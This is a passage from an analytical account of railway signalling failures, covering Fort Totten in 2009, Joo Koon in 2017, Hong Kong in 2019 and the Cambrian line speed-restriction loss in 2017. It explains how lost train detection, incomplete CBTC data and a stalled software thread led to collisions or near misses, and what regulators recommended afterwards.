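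Bobbing circuits also made nonexistent trains appear on the screens. To remove these "ghost trains", the software deleted any train whose blocks had all read as clear for 30 seconds. It deleted more than 1,000 a week without raising an alarm. The rule worked well for ghosts, but the software could not distinguish them from a real train that had stopped in a block unable to detect it. Train 214 had disappeared from the screens about half a minute before train 112 hit it.

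The NTSB did not fault the controllers. It was unclear what WMATA expected them to do about a track circuit alarm, and the number of alarms would have desensitised them to the malfunctions. Their screens were also designed to manage traffic, not to warn of collisions.

### Work order 7169867

One warning did reach people, and they wrote it down. The crew that fitted the new bond at B2-304 finished just before trains began running on 17 June, but the block was still bobbing. The crew leader telephoned her supervisor, who told her to stay and watch two trains go through. While they waited, the crew replaced a circuit card, which made no difference. The crew leader said the circuit detected the first train properly, but according to the recorded data it did not. Just before 6 am she told the maintenance desk that B2-304 and the adjacent block, B2-312, were still bobbing but that the crew had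 seen no problem with detection. The crew then went off duty.

At 6:50 am the maintenance desk opened work order 7169867 for B2-304, but none for B2-312. The work order described B2-304 as bobbing and did not indicate that the circuit was also failing to detect trains.

A second crew came to the area for routine maintenance later that day or on 18 June; the NTSB's report gives both dates. They did not know about the work order. They laid a single shunt at the transmitter end, as the 1982 instruction required, and the circuit detected it. The block then began bobbing. The crew measured the voltage and found it consistent with earlier readings. They made no adjustment because the circuit had just passed its safety test. The bobbing stopped while they were still investigating, so they did not report it.

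Nobody worked on order 7169867 before the collision. Shift supervisors were responsible for reviewing open work orders in their areas, while managers reviewed a separate list of "incident tickets". Only the control centre's transportation staff could start these tickets, except those for temporary speed restrictions. This work order had no ticket, so it never appeared on the managers' list.

WMATA had also failed to resolve an earlier complaint about the same block, B2-304. It opened a work order for bobbing in February 2008, recorded the work as complete in September and closed the order without stating what anyone had done, but the bobbing continued.

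Between 17 and 22 June 2009, WMATA completed 39 preventive and nine corrective work orders. The superintendent of communications said that most dealt with faults that prevented controllers from setting routes, and that any fault affecting train movements took priority. This is a reasonable way to keep trains on time, but it puts a circuit that fails to detect trains near the bottom of the list, because it hardly delays them.

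The supervisor of the installation crew told investigators that he would want technicians to shut down a faulty circuit and deal with the consequences later, but he doubted that everyone learned this. "The mentality now is move trains," he said. He knew of no case in which technicians had taken a section of track out of service over a bobbing circuit or a failed test. But technicians had done so with B1-245 in January 2008, so they had a way to stop trains from relying on a suspect circuit. On 17 June, however, their test had passed, two trains had gone through without apparent trouble, and the morning service was already running.

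### Checking for lost trains since 2009

On 13 July 2009, three weeks after the collision, the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation that WMATA check track occupancy data in real time, so that the loss of a train from the data would automatically raise an alert and lead staff to stop trains or restrict their speed. In its announcement, the NTSB described the existing system as open to a single-point failure because it had not stopped a train when it lost detection of the one ahead.

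WMATA replied that nobody sold such a system and that it would develop one. In the meantime, it began having an engineer use the loss-of-shunt tool every morning and evening, including weekends, to review the previous 24 hours for the entire railway. The engineer had two hours to notify the office responsible. WMATA also changed its test procedure so that technicians could not pass a bobbing circuit until they had found and corrected the cause. Under that rule, neither crew could have left B2-304 in service based on a shunt test.

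In November 2009, WMATA began testing an automatic version, which identified a lost train within minutes and emailed an on-call engineer. Its developers were also working on a more precise method with fewer false alarms. It would use the lengths of each train and block, and the train's maximum acceleration and braking, to work out which blocks the train could be occupying.

An alert within minutes would have exposed the fault in circuit B2-304 on the morning of 17 June, five days before the collision. It would not have helped if the first train the circuit failed to detect had also been the first to stop there. At Fort Totten, the collision came about a minute after the circuit stopped detecting train 214. To prevent a collision in such a case, the alert would have to stop trains automatically. WMATA considered using the alarm to cut off speed commands around a suspect block, but said this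 would need extensive design, installation and testing.

In 2010 the NTSB recommended that WMATA's safety, operations, maintenance and engineering staff, together with the unions, regularly review the data from trains and from AIM. It also recommended that WMATA check whether employees understood and acted on its bulletins.

By September 2012, the NTSB had closed its recommendations on real-time checking and on a programme to remove GRS modules of the type that failed, according to METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro completes 5 NTSB recs* (2012). The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), a regulator that can order WMATA to correct safety problems, does not list that generation among the main-line track circuits in its *Audit of Automatic Train Control (ATC) and Signals Program* (2024).

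WMATA had therefore dealt with the particular fault, but the audit, based mainly on visits and interviews in spring 2023, found that many of the habits around it remained. Metrorail was not reviewing, analysing and acting on its data about the health of the train control system, although its own safety plan required this. Its engineers generally looked at maintenance measurements only after a failure had delayed passengers, so a circuit could drift towards failure without an engineer noticing. The summary of this finding concerns maintenance data and is not evidence that WMATA had stopped looking for lost trains.

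The WMSC watched a crew test one of the newer types of track circuit. The technicians had to compare each reading with the value recorded at the circuit's last adjustment, and the current procedure allowed a difference of 10 percent. Instead, they compared each reading with recent ones and said they would fail a circuit only if it was "grossly" off. Comparing with recent readings hides gradual change. A reading that falls by 3 percent a month will always look close to the previous one, but after four months it will be more than 11 percent below the value recorded at the last adjustment.

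In 2022, WMATA's internal reviewers found that technicians' multimeters could not measure the range that shunt tests required, and that technicians were marking the inspections as complete anyway. Several told the WMSC that testing circuits according to the procedure was overkill. Staff were working from two versions of the maintenance manual, and crews were closing work orders before finishing the work. At Fort Totten, a June 2022 work order for an alarm that detects electrical ground faults was still waiting for attention in April 2023.

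The audit also credits WMATA with improvements. Managers now track bobbing circuits and document what staff do about those that recur, which would have made it harder to lose track of work order 7169867. Engineers must approve requests to postpone preventive maintenance, and WMATA has introduced hands-on training for particular types of track circuit. The WMSC required WMATA to propose a corrective plan for each finding within 30 days of the report.

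## Joo Koon, 2017, and Hong Kong, 2019: computers working from wrong or missing data

At Fort Totten, a stray electrical signal hid a train from a track circuit. Communications-based train control (CBTC) does not need a signal in the rails, because trains report their positions by radio, but its computers can protect only the trains and routes in their data. In Singapore in 2017, that data left out all or half of a train standing at a platform. In Hong Kong in 2019, a backup computer took control without the data that would have kept two trains from crossing each other's path. On both railways, the equipment that authorizes train movements worked as designed, but with incomplete data it sent one train into another. The French company Thales supplied the CBTC system in Singapore and belonged to the joint venture that supplied it in Hong Kong.

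Less evidence is public about the Singapore collision than about the Hong Kong one. Singapore's regulator, the Land Transport Authority (LTA), released only a summary of its findings, which were based on tests that both the supplier and the operator, SMRT, took part in. Hong Kong's regulator published a full report with the opinions of three outside experts.

### Joo Koon: two signalling systems on one line

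In November 2017, most of Singapore's East-West Line still used signalling about 30 years old, with fixed blocks and track circuits. The Tuas West Extension, which had opened at the western end in June, used only CBTC. Trains switched between the two systems at Pioneer station, one stop before Joo Koon.

The fullest account is Land Transport Guru's *CBTC Implementation Part 2*, an article on a rail enthusiasts' site that reports LTA's findings. East of Pioneer, CBTC ran in passive mode. The old signalling controlled the trains, while CBTC tracked them and collected data so that engineers could check its performance. West of Pioneer, CBTC ran in active mode and controlled the trains.

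Thales first connected the passive and active systems a day or two before the collision (the site's articles give different dates). While the two were separate, the active system would have put new protection around a faulty train when it arrived at Pioneer, but it did not do so after they were connected.

### The two protective bubbles

LTA and Thales described the protection around a train as a "bubble", a zone that no other train may enter. CBTC had two kinds.

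The normal bubble depends on constant communication between the train and the trackside equipment. At 5:38 am on 15 November, a train left Ulu Pandan Depot heading east, and its two onboard computers lost contact with each other. CBTC could no longer track the train accurately, so the train lost its normal bubble.

The system is designed to treat such a train as a "non-communicating obstruction". It puts a backup bubble around the train and moves the bubble along with it. The driver is then supposed to drive manually at no more than 18 km/h.

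The train lost its backup bubble at W210B, a set of points (the movable rails at a junction) just outside the depot. These were the only points that engineers had not yet fully modified to work with passive CBTC. The system could not read their position and registered them as "moving" indefinitely. The passive software had no provision for this, so it did not carry the bubble across the points, and the train went on without it. Thales's tests showed that the active software would have moved the bubble across correctly.

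Khaw Boon Wan, then transport minister, told Parliament that the failures had to occur in a specific sequence (Singapore Ministry of Transport, *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, 2018). The track layout made that sequence likely, because any train that left the depot eastbound with this onboard fault would go straight over W210B and lose its backup bubble too.

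The train then carried passengers to the eastern end of the line and back, and nobody noticed the missing bubble for about two and a half hours. The old signalling detected the train normally throughout. CBTC had imposed its 18 km/h limit but could not enforce it in passive mode, and the driver could not see the CBTC instruments on that part of the line. In *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers*, Giam, of the opposition Workers' Party, asked how often trains had lost their bubbles in passive mode without anyone noticing, since the system's logs should show it. The minister later called the case isolated and unprecedented, but he did not mention a search of the logs.

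### How six cars became three

*Signal fault to blame for Joo Koon MRT collision* (Almenoar and Lim, 2017) reported the explanation LTA gave on the evening of the collision. Earlier tests had shown that if a train's onboard computers lost contact with each other, CBTC would identify a six-car train as a three-car train. The computers are at opposite ends of the train, so presumably each could then account for only its own half. Thales had written a software module to protect against this error. According to Land Transport Guru's *Joo Koon Train Collision*, that module creates the backup bubble. When the bubble disappeared at W210B, the train also lost its protection against being identified as the wrong length.

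If CBTC registered only the front three cars at Joo Koon, the following train would have headed for a point three car lengths too far forward. Three metro cars are much longer than the gap between the two trains, so the following train would have hit the cars missing from the data.

Later official accounts emphasize the length less and describe a train with no bubble at all, so it is unclear whether CBTC registered a short train or, in effect, no train. Either error would have let the following train move.

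### The collision at Joo Koon

The fault became visible when the train switched to active CBTC at Pioneer. The driver reported it, and the control centre decided to take the train out of service. He drove it manually to Joo Koon to let the passengers off. The following train, with 517 people on board, stayed in automatic mode and was also limited to 18 km/h.

Although both bubbles were gone, other safeguards kept the trains apart until 8:20 am.

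| Time | The faulty train | What kept the following train back |
|---|---|---|
| From 5:38 am | Runs in passenger service as far as Pioneer | The track circuits of the old signalling |
| Before 8:18 | Drives manually from Pioneer to Joo Koon | The route set for the faulty train, which it has not yet completed |
| 8:18 to 8:20 | Stands at Joo Koon with the platform doors open | A rule that keeps trains out of a station while the platform doors are manually open |
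| 8:20 | Has closed the doors and is about to leave | Nothing |

The driver of the faulty train had to close the platform doors before he could leave. Closing them cancelled the last safeguard, and the following train accelerated automatically. About ten seconds later it hit the faulty train at about 16 km/h and pushed it forward by roughly the distance between two doors. The collision injured 36 passengers and two staff, according to LTA's count as reported by the motoring magazine Torque (2017). A ministerial reply in January 2018 gave a total of 37 injured, including four staff.

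LTA at first said the following train had stopped 10.7 metres behind the faulty one. Six days later it gave the distance as 36 metres, based on the train's logs. The timing supports the later figure. A speed of 16 km/h is 4.44 metres per second, so a train that accelerates steadily to that speed averages 2.22 metres per second and covers 10.7 metres in less than five seconds, half the reported time. For a gap of 36 metres, suppose the train accelerated at a brisk 1.17 metres per second per second for about four seconds and then held its speed. In ten seconds it would cover

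d = vt − v²/2a = 4.44 × 10 − 4.44²/(2 × 1.17) ≈ 36 metres.

By the same figures, the driver would have had to brake within about eight seconds of the train starting to move, or sooner if the brakes took time to act. This assumes braking at 1 metre per second per second, about the rate in the Fort Totten reconstruction, at which a train needs roughly 10 metres to stop from 16 km/h.

### What the driver and the control centre knew

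The control centre's staff and the driver of the first train knew that its CBTC equipment was faulty. According to the minister's oral reply, neither the staff nor the drivers knew that the backup bubble could disappear. Their training had taught them that at least one bubble would always remain. Torque reported from the parliamentary debate that the staff left the following train in automatic mode because they expected the backup bubble to protect the faulty train.

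The minister said that if the staff had known, the driver of the following train could have switched to manual driving or, as a last resort, pressed the emergency stop button. He first told Parliament that the driver had to leave automatic mode before using the emergency brakes, then corrected himself and said they also work in automatic mode. The train's logs showed that the driver had not applied the emergency brakes in time to avoid the collision.

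LTA's *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents* later attributed the collision to the CBTC software and not to SMRT's actions, and Thales accepted full responsibility for its part. Still, the control centre knew enough to have the faulty train driven manually, and it could have done the same with the following train without knowing exactly what had gone wrong.

### Hong Kong: why the new system had a third computer

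In 2015, Hong Kong's metro operator, the MTR Corporation, ordered new signalling from a joint venture of Alstom and Thales for seven lines, starting with the Tsuen Wan Line. Engineers could test the new system on the track for only about two hours a night, when no passenger trains were running.

In this version of CBTC, a trackside computer called a zone controller spaces the trains. It also prevents two trains from entering a crossover, a track that links two parallel tracks, at the same time. A signalling system of this kind usually has two zone controllers, but the new system had three, according to the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by the regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD).

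| Zone controller | When it controls the trains | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | In normal operation | The full set |
| Hot standby | If the primary fails | The full set, always synchronised with the primary |
| Warm standby | If the primary and the hot standby both fail | Part of the set, updated ten times a second; it has to rebuild the rest after taking over |

MTR specified the third computer in the contract to make the system more reliable and available, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021). If a railway has only two zone controllers and both fail, trains have to stop, which is safe but strands passengers. Felix Schmid, a signalling specialist consulted by EMSD, said MTR asked for the third computer to meet its strict availability target. TPD System Asia, a safety consultancy also working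 for EMSD, found that nobody had clearly shown a need for the third computer.

The third computer had incomplete data by design. A hot standby holds the same data as the primary, so bad data that causes one to fail can cause the other to fail too. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. To protect the warm standby from it, the designers did not copy six kinds of route data, including data on "conflict zones", where one train's route can cross another's. The warm standby was supposed to rebuild the conflict zone data in four steps:

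1. It prepares an empty space in its memory.
2. It collects live data from the trackside and signalling equipment, such as which trains and routes are using each zone.
3. A subroutine, a small section of the program, combines this with stored data that identifies each zone and the number of routes through it.
4. The automatic train protection (ATP) uses the completed record to keep a second train out of an occupied zone.

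The subroutine in step 3 never ran. According to a paper submitted to the Hong Kong Legislative Council, the contractor found in June 2017 that the program did not follow the original design, and introduced the error in July when it changed the code to correct this.

When the warm standby took control, its data therefore did not include the conflict zone at Central station. As with a speed restriction missing from a database, ATP had no limit to enforce. The designers had accepted incomplete data so that one kind of fault would not stop the trains, but a mistake in rebuilding that data allowed trains to collide.

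### The collision at Central

On the night of 18 March 2019, MTR ran 34 trains without passengers to simulate a rush hour in which both the primary and the hot standby failed. The drill was meant to train staff and check that the railway could keep running on the warm standby. The old signalling was disconnected during the drill, so it could not intervene.

The warm standby took over the section from Central to Sham Shui Po. At 2:44 am, one train was leaving Central for Admiralty over the crossover, while another was arriving from Admiralty and needed the same crossover to reach platform 1. A working system would have held one of them back, but the warm standby had no record of the conflict and let both enter the crossover.

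The arriving train was moving at 19 km/h when it hit the departing train, which was moving at 31 km/h. The driver of the arriving train pressed the emergency stop button before the impact, but the train did not stop in time. The collision damaged the second, third and fourth cars of the departing train and derailed two of the arriving train's bogies (wheel assemblies). Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

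### The tests that could have found the faults

EMSD reproduced the Hong Kong collision on simulators, using the same software and scenario. Hong Kong Free Press' *Signal system supplier confirms software issue* (2019) reports that the suppliers had already re-enacted it in their Toronto laboratory on the day it happened and found a software problem. Running the same simulation a day earlier would very probably have revealed the error without putting any train at risk.

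Neither the factory tests nor the earlier track tests had covered the full set of conflicting routes when the primary and hot standby computers had both failed and the warm standby was in control. An IEEE standard for testing CBTC calls for as much simulation as possible before the equipment leaves the factory. A lawmaker told the South China Morning Post that MTR and Thales disagreed afterwards about whether MTR should have asked for a simulation of this situation.

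Reviewing the code was less likely to help, because the design documents were incomplete. They listed some data that the primary would not copy to the warm standby, such as requests for routes, but did not mention conflict zones. A reviewer who compared the program with the documents would have found no requirement about conflict zones to check it against. The contractor's extra software checks, which began in October 2018 and were mostly complete by 1 March 2019, missed the error. An independent software audit was due in February but was not finished. EMSD thought the audit might have found the error, while its consultants thought it might not have.

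Eight earlier drills had passed without trouble. They covered two simulated signalling failures and events such as broken-down trains, faulty points, power failures and an evacuation of the control centre. In its list of drills, MTR describes only the ninth as simulating a failure of the zone controllers, so the eight successes are weak evidence that the warm standby was safe.

MTR had also received a more general warning from Arthur D Little, a consultancy it had hired to assess the system's safety before passengers used it. In October 2018 the consultancy reported weaknesses in how the project assured safety. On 6 February 2019, and again on 5 March, it told MTR that it did not believe the system fully met international standards. The consultancy had found that the core software still contained many potential safety anomalies after certification, and it considered the likelihood of an unsafe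 incident unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills.

The assessor's contract covered passenger service but not whether the system was ready for tests with trains. TPD System Asia found communication so poor that people had misread a PowerPoint presentation as permission to hold the drills. In MTR's defence, Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert who also advised EMSD, noted that nobody had clearly told the company that further testing carried an unacceptable risk. The assessor didn't identify the warm standby in its warnings either, but they gave MTR a good reason to require a simulation before it sent 34 trains, with drivers on board, to try out a backup that had never been fully tested.

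Smith also said more generally that simulations can cover only the situations their designers imagine, and that testing complex software for every possibility may be impossible. This applies more to Joo Koon than to Hong Kong, because Thales had not anticipated points that registered as "moving" forever. In Hong Kong, MTR had already chosen the scenario for its drill, so the contractor only needed to simulate it first.

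At Joo Koon, earlier tests had found the error in train length, and Thales had responded with a workaround, but there was no check to detect when the workaround stopped working. For more than two hours, the old track circuits detected the faulty train while CBTC had no bubble around it. An automatic comparison of the two systems could have exposed the mismatch before the train reached Pioneer. Passive mode was a good time to make that comparison because it was meant to find such problems before CBTC took control.

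### Remedies, and Hong Kong's signalling in 2026

Thales finished modifying the points at W210B the day after the Joo Koon collision. It also promised to change the software so that the backup bubble would cross any set of points, whatever their recorded position, in both active and passive mode. SMRT told its drivers to be more vigilant, even in automatic mode.

LTA also separated the two signalling systems. From 20 November 2017 until late May 2018, passengers had to take a bus between Joo Koon and Gul Circle, the next station west, while engineers converted the rest of the line to CBTC. Thales set up a simulation laboratory in Singapore so that LTA and SMRT could test software under local conditions before using it on the railway.

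By May 2019 the whole line was using CBTC. The Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2019) states that a similar incident would not recur. That is reasonable for faults that arise from running old and new signalling together. It does not extend to other errors in CBTC software, and the Hong Kong collision happened with the old signalling disconnected.

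In Hong Kong, MTR suspended all train tests of the new signalling. EMSD, the regulator, would not let them resume on the Tsuen Wan Line until MTR had completed its remedial work and EMSD had confirmed the system was safe. MTR promised to extend the safety assessor's role to tests on the track, simulate more scenarios on its training equipment and set up a committee with the contractor to oversee test safety. Its investigation panel also recommended replacing the contractor's software design and development team, according to Tang's (2019) blog summary, *18 March 2019 TWL MTR crash report*.

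The most direct remedy was to do without the third computer, the warm standby. By 2021 the plan was to open the Tsuen Wan Line with only the primary and hot standby computers, and the government said the warm standby would not enter passenger service unless it was safe. This removed the part of the design that had failed, but gave up some of the availability MTR had wanted.

MTR switched the line to the new signalling on Sunday 15 March 2026, almost eight years after its original target of May 2018. The Standard's *MTR completes Tsuen Wan Line new signalling system switch* reports that trains ran normally on the first day, though some stopped slightly out of position and some platform doors needed adjusting. MTR kept the old signalling as a backup. It plans to convert the Island Line in 2027 and to finish the Kwun Tong and Tseung Kwan O lines by 2029.

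## The Cambrian line, 2017: a screen that showed speed limits the trains were not receiving

In Singapore and Hong Kong, the computers had incomplete data about trains and routes. On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, trains were not receiving seven temporary speed limits, but the screen that signallers used to check the limits showed all seven in place. At about 10:02 am on 20 October 2017, a passenger train approached a level crossing between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h, although the temporary limit there was 30 km/h. There was no accident. RAIB found that three earlier trains had also run without the limits that morning.

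All seven limits were meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train and get across. Someone who should have had 16 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h would have had six seconds if it was travelling at 80 km/h.

Network Rail owns the line and employs its signallers. It had used the Cambrian lines as Britain's pilot for ERTMS since 2011, with equipment from Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi. In-cab signalling has since reached the East Coast Main Line (Network Rail, *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era*, 2026). The 2017 incident is separate from the 2024 collision on the Cambrian route, which killed one person (Cambrian News, *Rail investigators hope lessons will be learned following fatal train crash*, 2026).

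### How a speed restriction reached the cab

On most British lines, signs beside the track mark a temporary speed restriction, and magnets between the rails set off a warning in the cab. The Cambrian lines had no such signs. Drivers could read about restrictions in a printed weekly notice, but while driving they relied on the cab screen. A restriction reached that screen in four steps:

1. A signaller at the Machynlleth control centre typed in an identity for the restriction, its speed limit, and where it started and ended.
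2. A server converted the location from kilometres into distances from the nearest group of balises on the track. For example, a restriction from 102.15 to 102.80 km might become one from 350 metres before a balise group to 300 metres after it. The server saved both versions and sent the second to the radio block centre.
3. The radio block centre stored the restriction and included it in the movement authorities it sent by radio.
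4. The computer on the train lowered the permitted speed on the driver's screen and enforced it.

The signallers' terminal and the server made up a sub-system called GEST, from the French for managing temporary signalling. The radio block centre repeatedly reported which restrictions it held, and the server compared them with what the signallers had entered. The terminal showed the result as coloured flags on a diagram of the line. According to RAIB's interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), white meant that a signaller had prepared a restriction but the trains were not yet receiving it, green meant that the system had confirmed it was in force, and red meant an error. Trains were not supposed to run while any flag was red.

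The radio block centre kept permanent speed limits through a restart but lost temporary ones, so GEST had to send the temporary restrictions again each time. The signallers then had to compare the flags with a printed list and click a button to let trains run.

### The restart on 19 October

Just after 11 pm on 19 October, a train at Machynlleth requested part of a movement authority that it had already given up and that now belonged to another train. The radio block centre's programmers had designed it to restart itself after such a conflict, because a controlled restart is safer than an unpredictable response. This happened 10 to 12 times a year.

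The program on the GEST server had several threads, parts that run side by side. One exchanged data with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' terminal. A third, the Operation thread, passed data between the first two and compared the two sets of restrictions. Those first two threads checked their links every half second and raised an alarm if a link failed, but nothing monitored the Operation thread.

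RAIB concluded that the Operation thread had stopped. The restart then went as follows:

1. The radio block centre restarted and lost the temporary restrictions from its memory.
2. GEST should have sent them again, but this was the Operation thread's job, so it sent nothing.
3. With no restrictions in its memory, the radio block centre prepared to issue movement authorities at the normal speeds.
4. The terminal received new data only when the Operation thread registered a change. It received none, so it continued to show the data from before the restart, with green flags for all seven restrictions.
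5. The server should have kept the unlock button inactive because the two sets of data no longer matched. This safeguard failed too, and the button became active.
6. Everything on the terminal indicated that the restrictions were in force, and staff authorised normal working at about 11:19 pm.

The signallers' check on the Cambrian line depended on the same software thread as the upload it was meant to check, just as the controllers' screens at Fort Totten had relied on the same track circuits as the speed commands.

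There were signs of the fault, but staff had no reason to look for them. In a normal restart, the flags turn red, disappear and come back in green one at a time. With the thread stopped, they all came back at once, already green, but the procedure did not require signallers to watch the sequence. In laboratory tests, the server also briefly displayed an "unknown exception" message when the thread failed. At Machynlleth, that message would have appeared on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works, and neither the staff's training nor the manual explained it. The signallers' own terminal would have shown an error if they had tried to enter a new restriction, but nobody needed to enter one.

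### How the fourth driver's report exposed the failure

Services began at 7:17 am, and the first three drivers over the affected line reported nothing wrong. The fourth was driving the 8:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli. After passing through the 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, he mentioned to the signaller that the speeds on his screen did not reflect the temporary restrictions. According to Modern Railways, he reported that long-standing restrictions were missing. A technician investigated and found that no train was receiving any of the temporary restrictions.

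With no trackside signs, the driver must have known about the restrictions from memory or from the weekly notice, though RAIB does not specify which. The restriction near Llanaber had been there since 2014, and all seven were well past the six months that industry standards normally allow, because Network Rail planned to close or upgrade the crossings instead of lowering the permanent speed limit. Their age probably helped, since a driver is more likely to notice that a limit is missing if he has obeyed it for three years than if it was imposed the day before. The same failure would have removed a new restriction over damaged track, which drivers would have been less likely to remember and where the consequences could have been worse.

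The rule book required all four drivers to know the restrictions and report any that were missing. RAIB reminded drivers to report such discrepancies promptly, but it made no recommendation about their use of the weekly notices, reasoning that ERTMS is meant to enforce temporary limits to SIL 4 without depending on anyone's memory. RAIB also noted that staff rely heavily on the speeds ERTMS displays, and that this may override what they recall from the notices. Four drivers is a small sample, and RAIB did not establish why three of them reported nothing, but it would be unwise to rely on drivers to catch errors in a display they have good reason to trust.

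### The evidence lost in restoring the service

At about 10:11 am, nine minutes after the train passed through the restriction, the technician restarted the radio block centre, hoping the restrictions would reload, but they did not. After several more attempts, he called an Ansaldo engineer at about 11:51. By then staff were running trains in degraded mode. The engineer asked about the flags, and several people at the control centre confirmed that they were still green.

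The engineer eventually had the technician delete the restrictions from the GEST database and re-enter them by hand. A test train confirmed that the restrictions were reaching the cab, and normal running resumed at 3:50 pm. Staff had deleted the database in the process, and new data had overwritten the GEST event log. Neither Network Rail nor Ansaldo had provided guidance on what to save. The two men saved a separate maintenance log, SILAM, but not the GEST records, which had never been useful before.

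The surviving data proved that the display had been wrong. The SILAM log showed no temporary restrictions in the radio block centre, and the trains' recorders showed that none had reached the cabs. Finding the cause took much longer. Few of the original design documents were available, so the supplier's engineers had to work out how GEST worked from the software itself. They built a replica in France and reproduced the failure in August 2018. Stopping the Operation thread had exactly the effects seen at Machynlleth, while every other fault they tried would have caused an alert or a log entry that was absent in 2017.

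They then looked for something that could stop the thread. The database held each restriction twice under the same identity, once in kilometres and once relative to a balise group. If one identity had become corrupted, the thread would have failed to find a matching pair and stopped. It read the database only after a server reset, when the standby server took over. On this explanation, the data had to become corrupted, then the servers had to switch over, and then the radio block centre had to restart. According to records, the restrictions had reloaded correctly after the previous restart, on 27 September. The first two events must therefore have occurred in the following 22 days, and GEST could have been broken for much of that time while the radio block centre still sent trains the right limits from its own memory.

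The technician's improvised tests support this account. When he restarted one server with data copied from the other, he saw the same "unknown exception" message that later appeared in the laboratory. After he cleared the suspect database, the server restarted normally.

RAIB called database corruption only the probable cause. It could not establish whether a person, a software error or failing hardware had changed the data, although the maintenance journal had no entry of anyone opening the database. It also could not rule out another bug, a power problem or electromagnetic interference. In *Investigating Software Failures* (2021), RAIB inspector Richard Brown warned investigators that finding one fault that fits does not mean there isn't another. He also listed the lack of independent test facilities as an obstacle to investigating software. On the Cambrian, the supplier of the faulty product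 ran the laboratory tests, though RAIB reviewed the results and asked for more.

The uncertainty about what stopped the thread has little bearing on the design flaw RAIB set out to explain, which is that a single stoppage disabled both the upload and the check on it.

### The missing independent check

The radio block centre had to meet SIL 4, but Ansaldo designed GEST only to SIL 2. While the radio block centre held the restrictions, it protected them to the higher standard, but after each restart the data came from GEST. Brown describes this as a general hazard of connected systems, in which a safety-critical function unintentionally moves into a less reliable part.

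Ansaldo's designers knew about the gap and added the signallers' visual check to close it. The check was useful only insofar as it was independent of the reload. Suppose, for illustration, that the reload fails in one restart out of 1,000 and that signallers independently overlook one failure in 100. Trains then run without restrictions after one restart in 100,000. At 11 restarts a year, that is about once in 9,000 years. But if the fault that stops the reload also keeps the flags green, the signallers miss every such failure, and trains run without restrictions about once in 90 years.

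Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements stated that the data for the display had to take a different path from the data for the trains. Ansaldo's engineers in France prepared the software requirements, and their colleagues in Spain wrote the program. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that separate paths were necessary.

The hazard analysis covered the possibility that GEST might display the wrong restrictions, and it led to a requirement that the display always match the data in the radio block centre. But the test for that requirement did not include a software failure of this kind, and Ansaldo could not produce any documented analysis of what would happen if one thread stopped. RAIB found that either separate data paths or a monitor on the Operation thread would have prevented the incident.

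HS1, the high-speed line from London to the Channel Tunnel, uses an older system that keeps the speed restrictions in the interlocking. When its control screens restart, they load their status from there. The ORR reported to RAIB in December 2020 that HS1 had concluded the Cambrian failure could not happen on its line in the same way.

### Approval on the strength of another project

GEST came from software for a Spanish high-speed line. Ansaldo adapted that software for both the Cambrian and a new high-speed line in eastern France. Much of the Cambrian safety case relied on documents from the French project, which was not yet finished. Ansaldo's safety report, countersigned by Network Rail, stated that the French product met its safety requirements but did not mention that the design could still change.

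The design changed on the French line, where track maintenance staff managed the temporary speed restrictions from a separate location. After each restart, the signallers would have had to ask them to check the list and unlock the system. To avoid this inconvenience, the French project moved the restrictions into memory that survived a restart, which also happened to remove the hazard. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales, but it considered the signallers' check sufficient.

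Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, had commented, in its most serious category, that it had seen no independent assessment of the French version of GEST. Ansaldo replied that no separate safety case for the product existed because the French railway, SNCF, had not asked for one. Instead it supplied SNCF's review of a document on the whole French signalling system. The assessor accepted this and closed the comment before the French line opened. Hitachi later told RAIB that a separate safety case would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB found that the documents used instead of a safety case were inadequate, and that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw.

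As the customer, Network Rail also had a duty to review the requirements. RAIB concluded that it probably lacked the experience to do this rigorously. It had hired contractors and set up expert groups, but had not asked them or the assessor to examine the GEST requirements critically. Another body assessed the installation against European rules, but it did not need to look at GEST in detail because GEST was outside the standardised part of ERTMS.

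RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, compared such systems to "black boxes" that engineers plug together without fully understanding how each can fail. He said that digital railways "need to detect when they have failed" and report the failure to the people who need to know.

Bearfield, Van Gulijk and Thomas (2022), in *Redefining rail systems verification and validation*, propose that customers review a supplier's safety case before signing the contract. They argue that this would have made the Cambrian failure much less likely, and they take the French change of memory as a sign that engineers could have recognised the problem. RAIB's findings don't support that inference, because the French project made the change for a different reason. The assessor asked for the right document but accepted a weaker one, so an earlier review would have helped only if the reviewer had been more insistent.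 The proposal had not yet been tried on a real project.

### The recommendations and what became of them

RAIB made five recommendations in December 2019. It cannot enforce them, but the ORR reports to it on what the companies have done.

| No. | Addressed to | What RAIB asked for | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network Rail | A mandatory procedure for its role as a customer for safety-critical software | A new industry standard | Closed, March 2023 |
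| 2 | Hitachi | A review of how it designs, checks and documents such software | A review of its processes | Implemented, December 2020 |
| 3 | Network Rail | Better recording and sharing of lessons from software failures | An online library of case studies, mostly from outside rail | Closed, March 2024 |
| 4 | Network Rail and Hitachi | A procedure for saving data after a failure on the Cambrian lines | An instruction to save data before restarting | Implemented, May 2021 |
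| 5 | Hitachi | A SIL 4 solution for restoring the right restrictions after a restart | Memory that keeps them through a restart | Closed, March 2024 |

RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) lists no concerns about any of the responses, although two were still open at the time.

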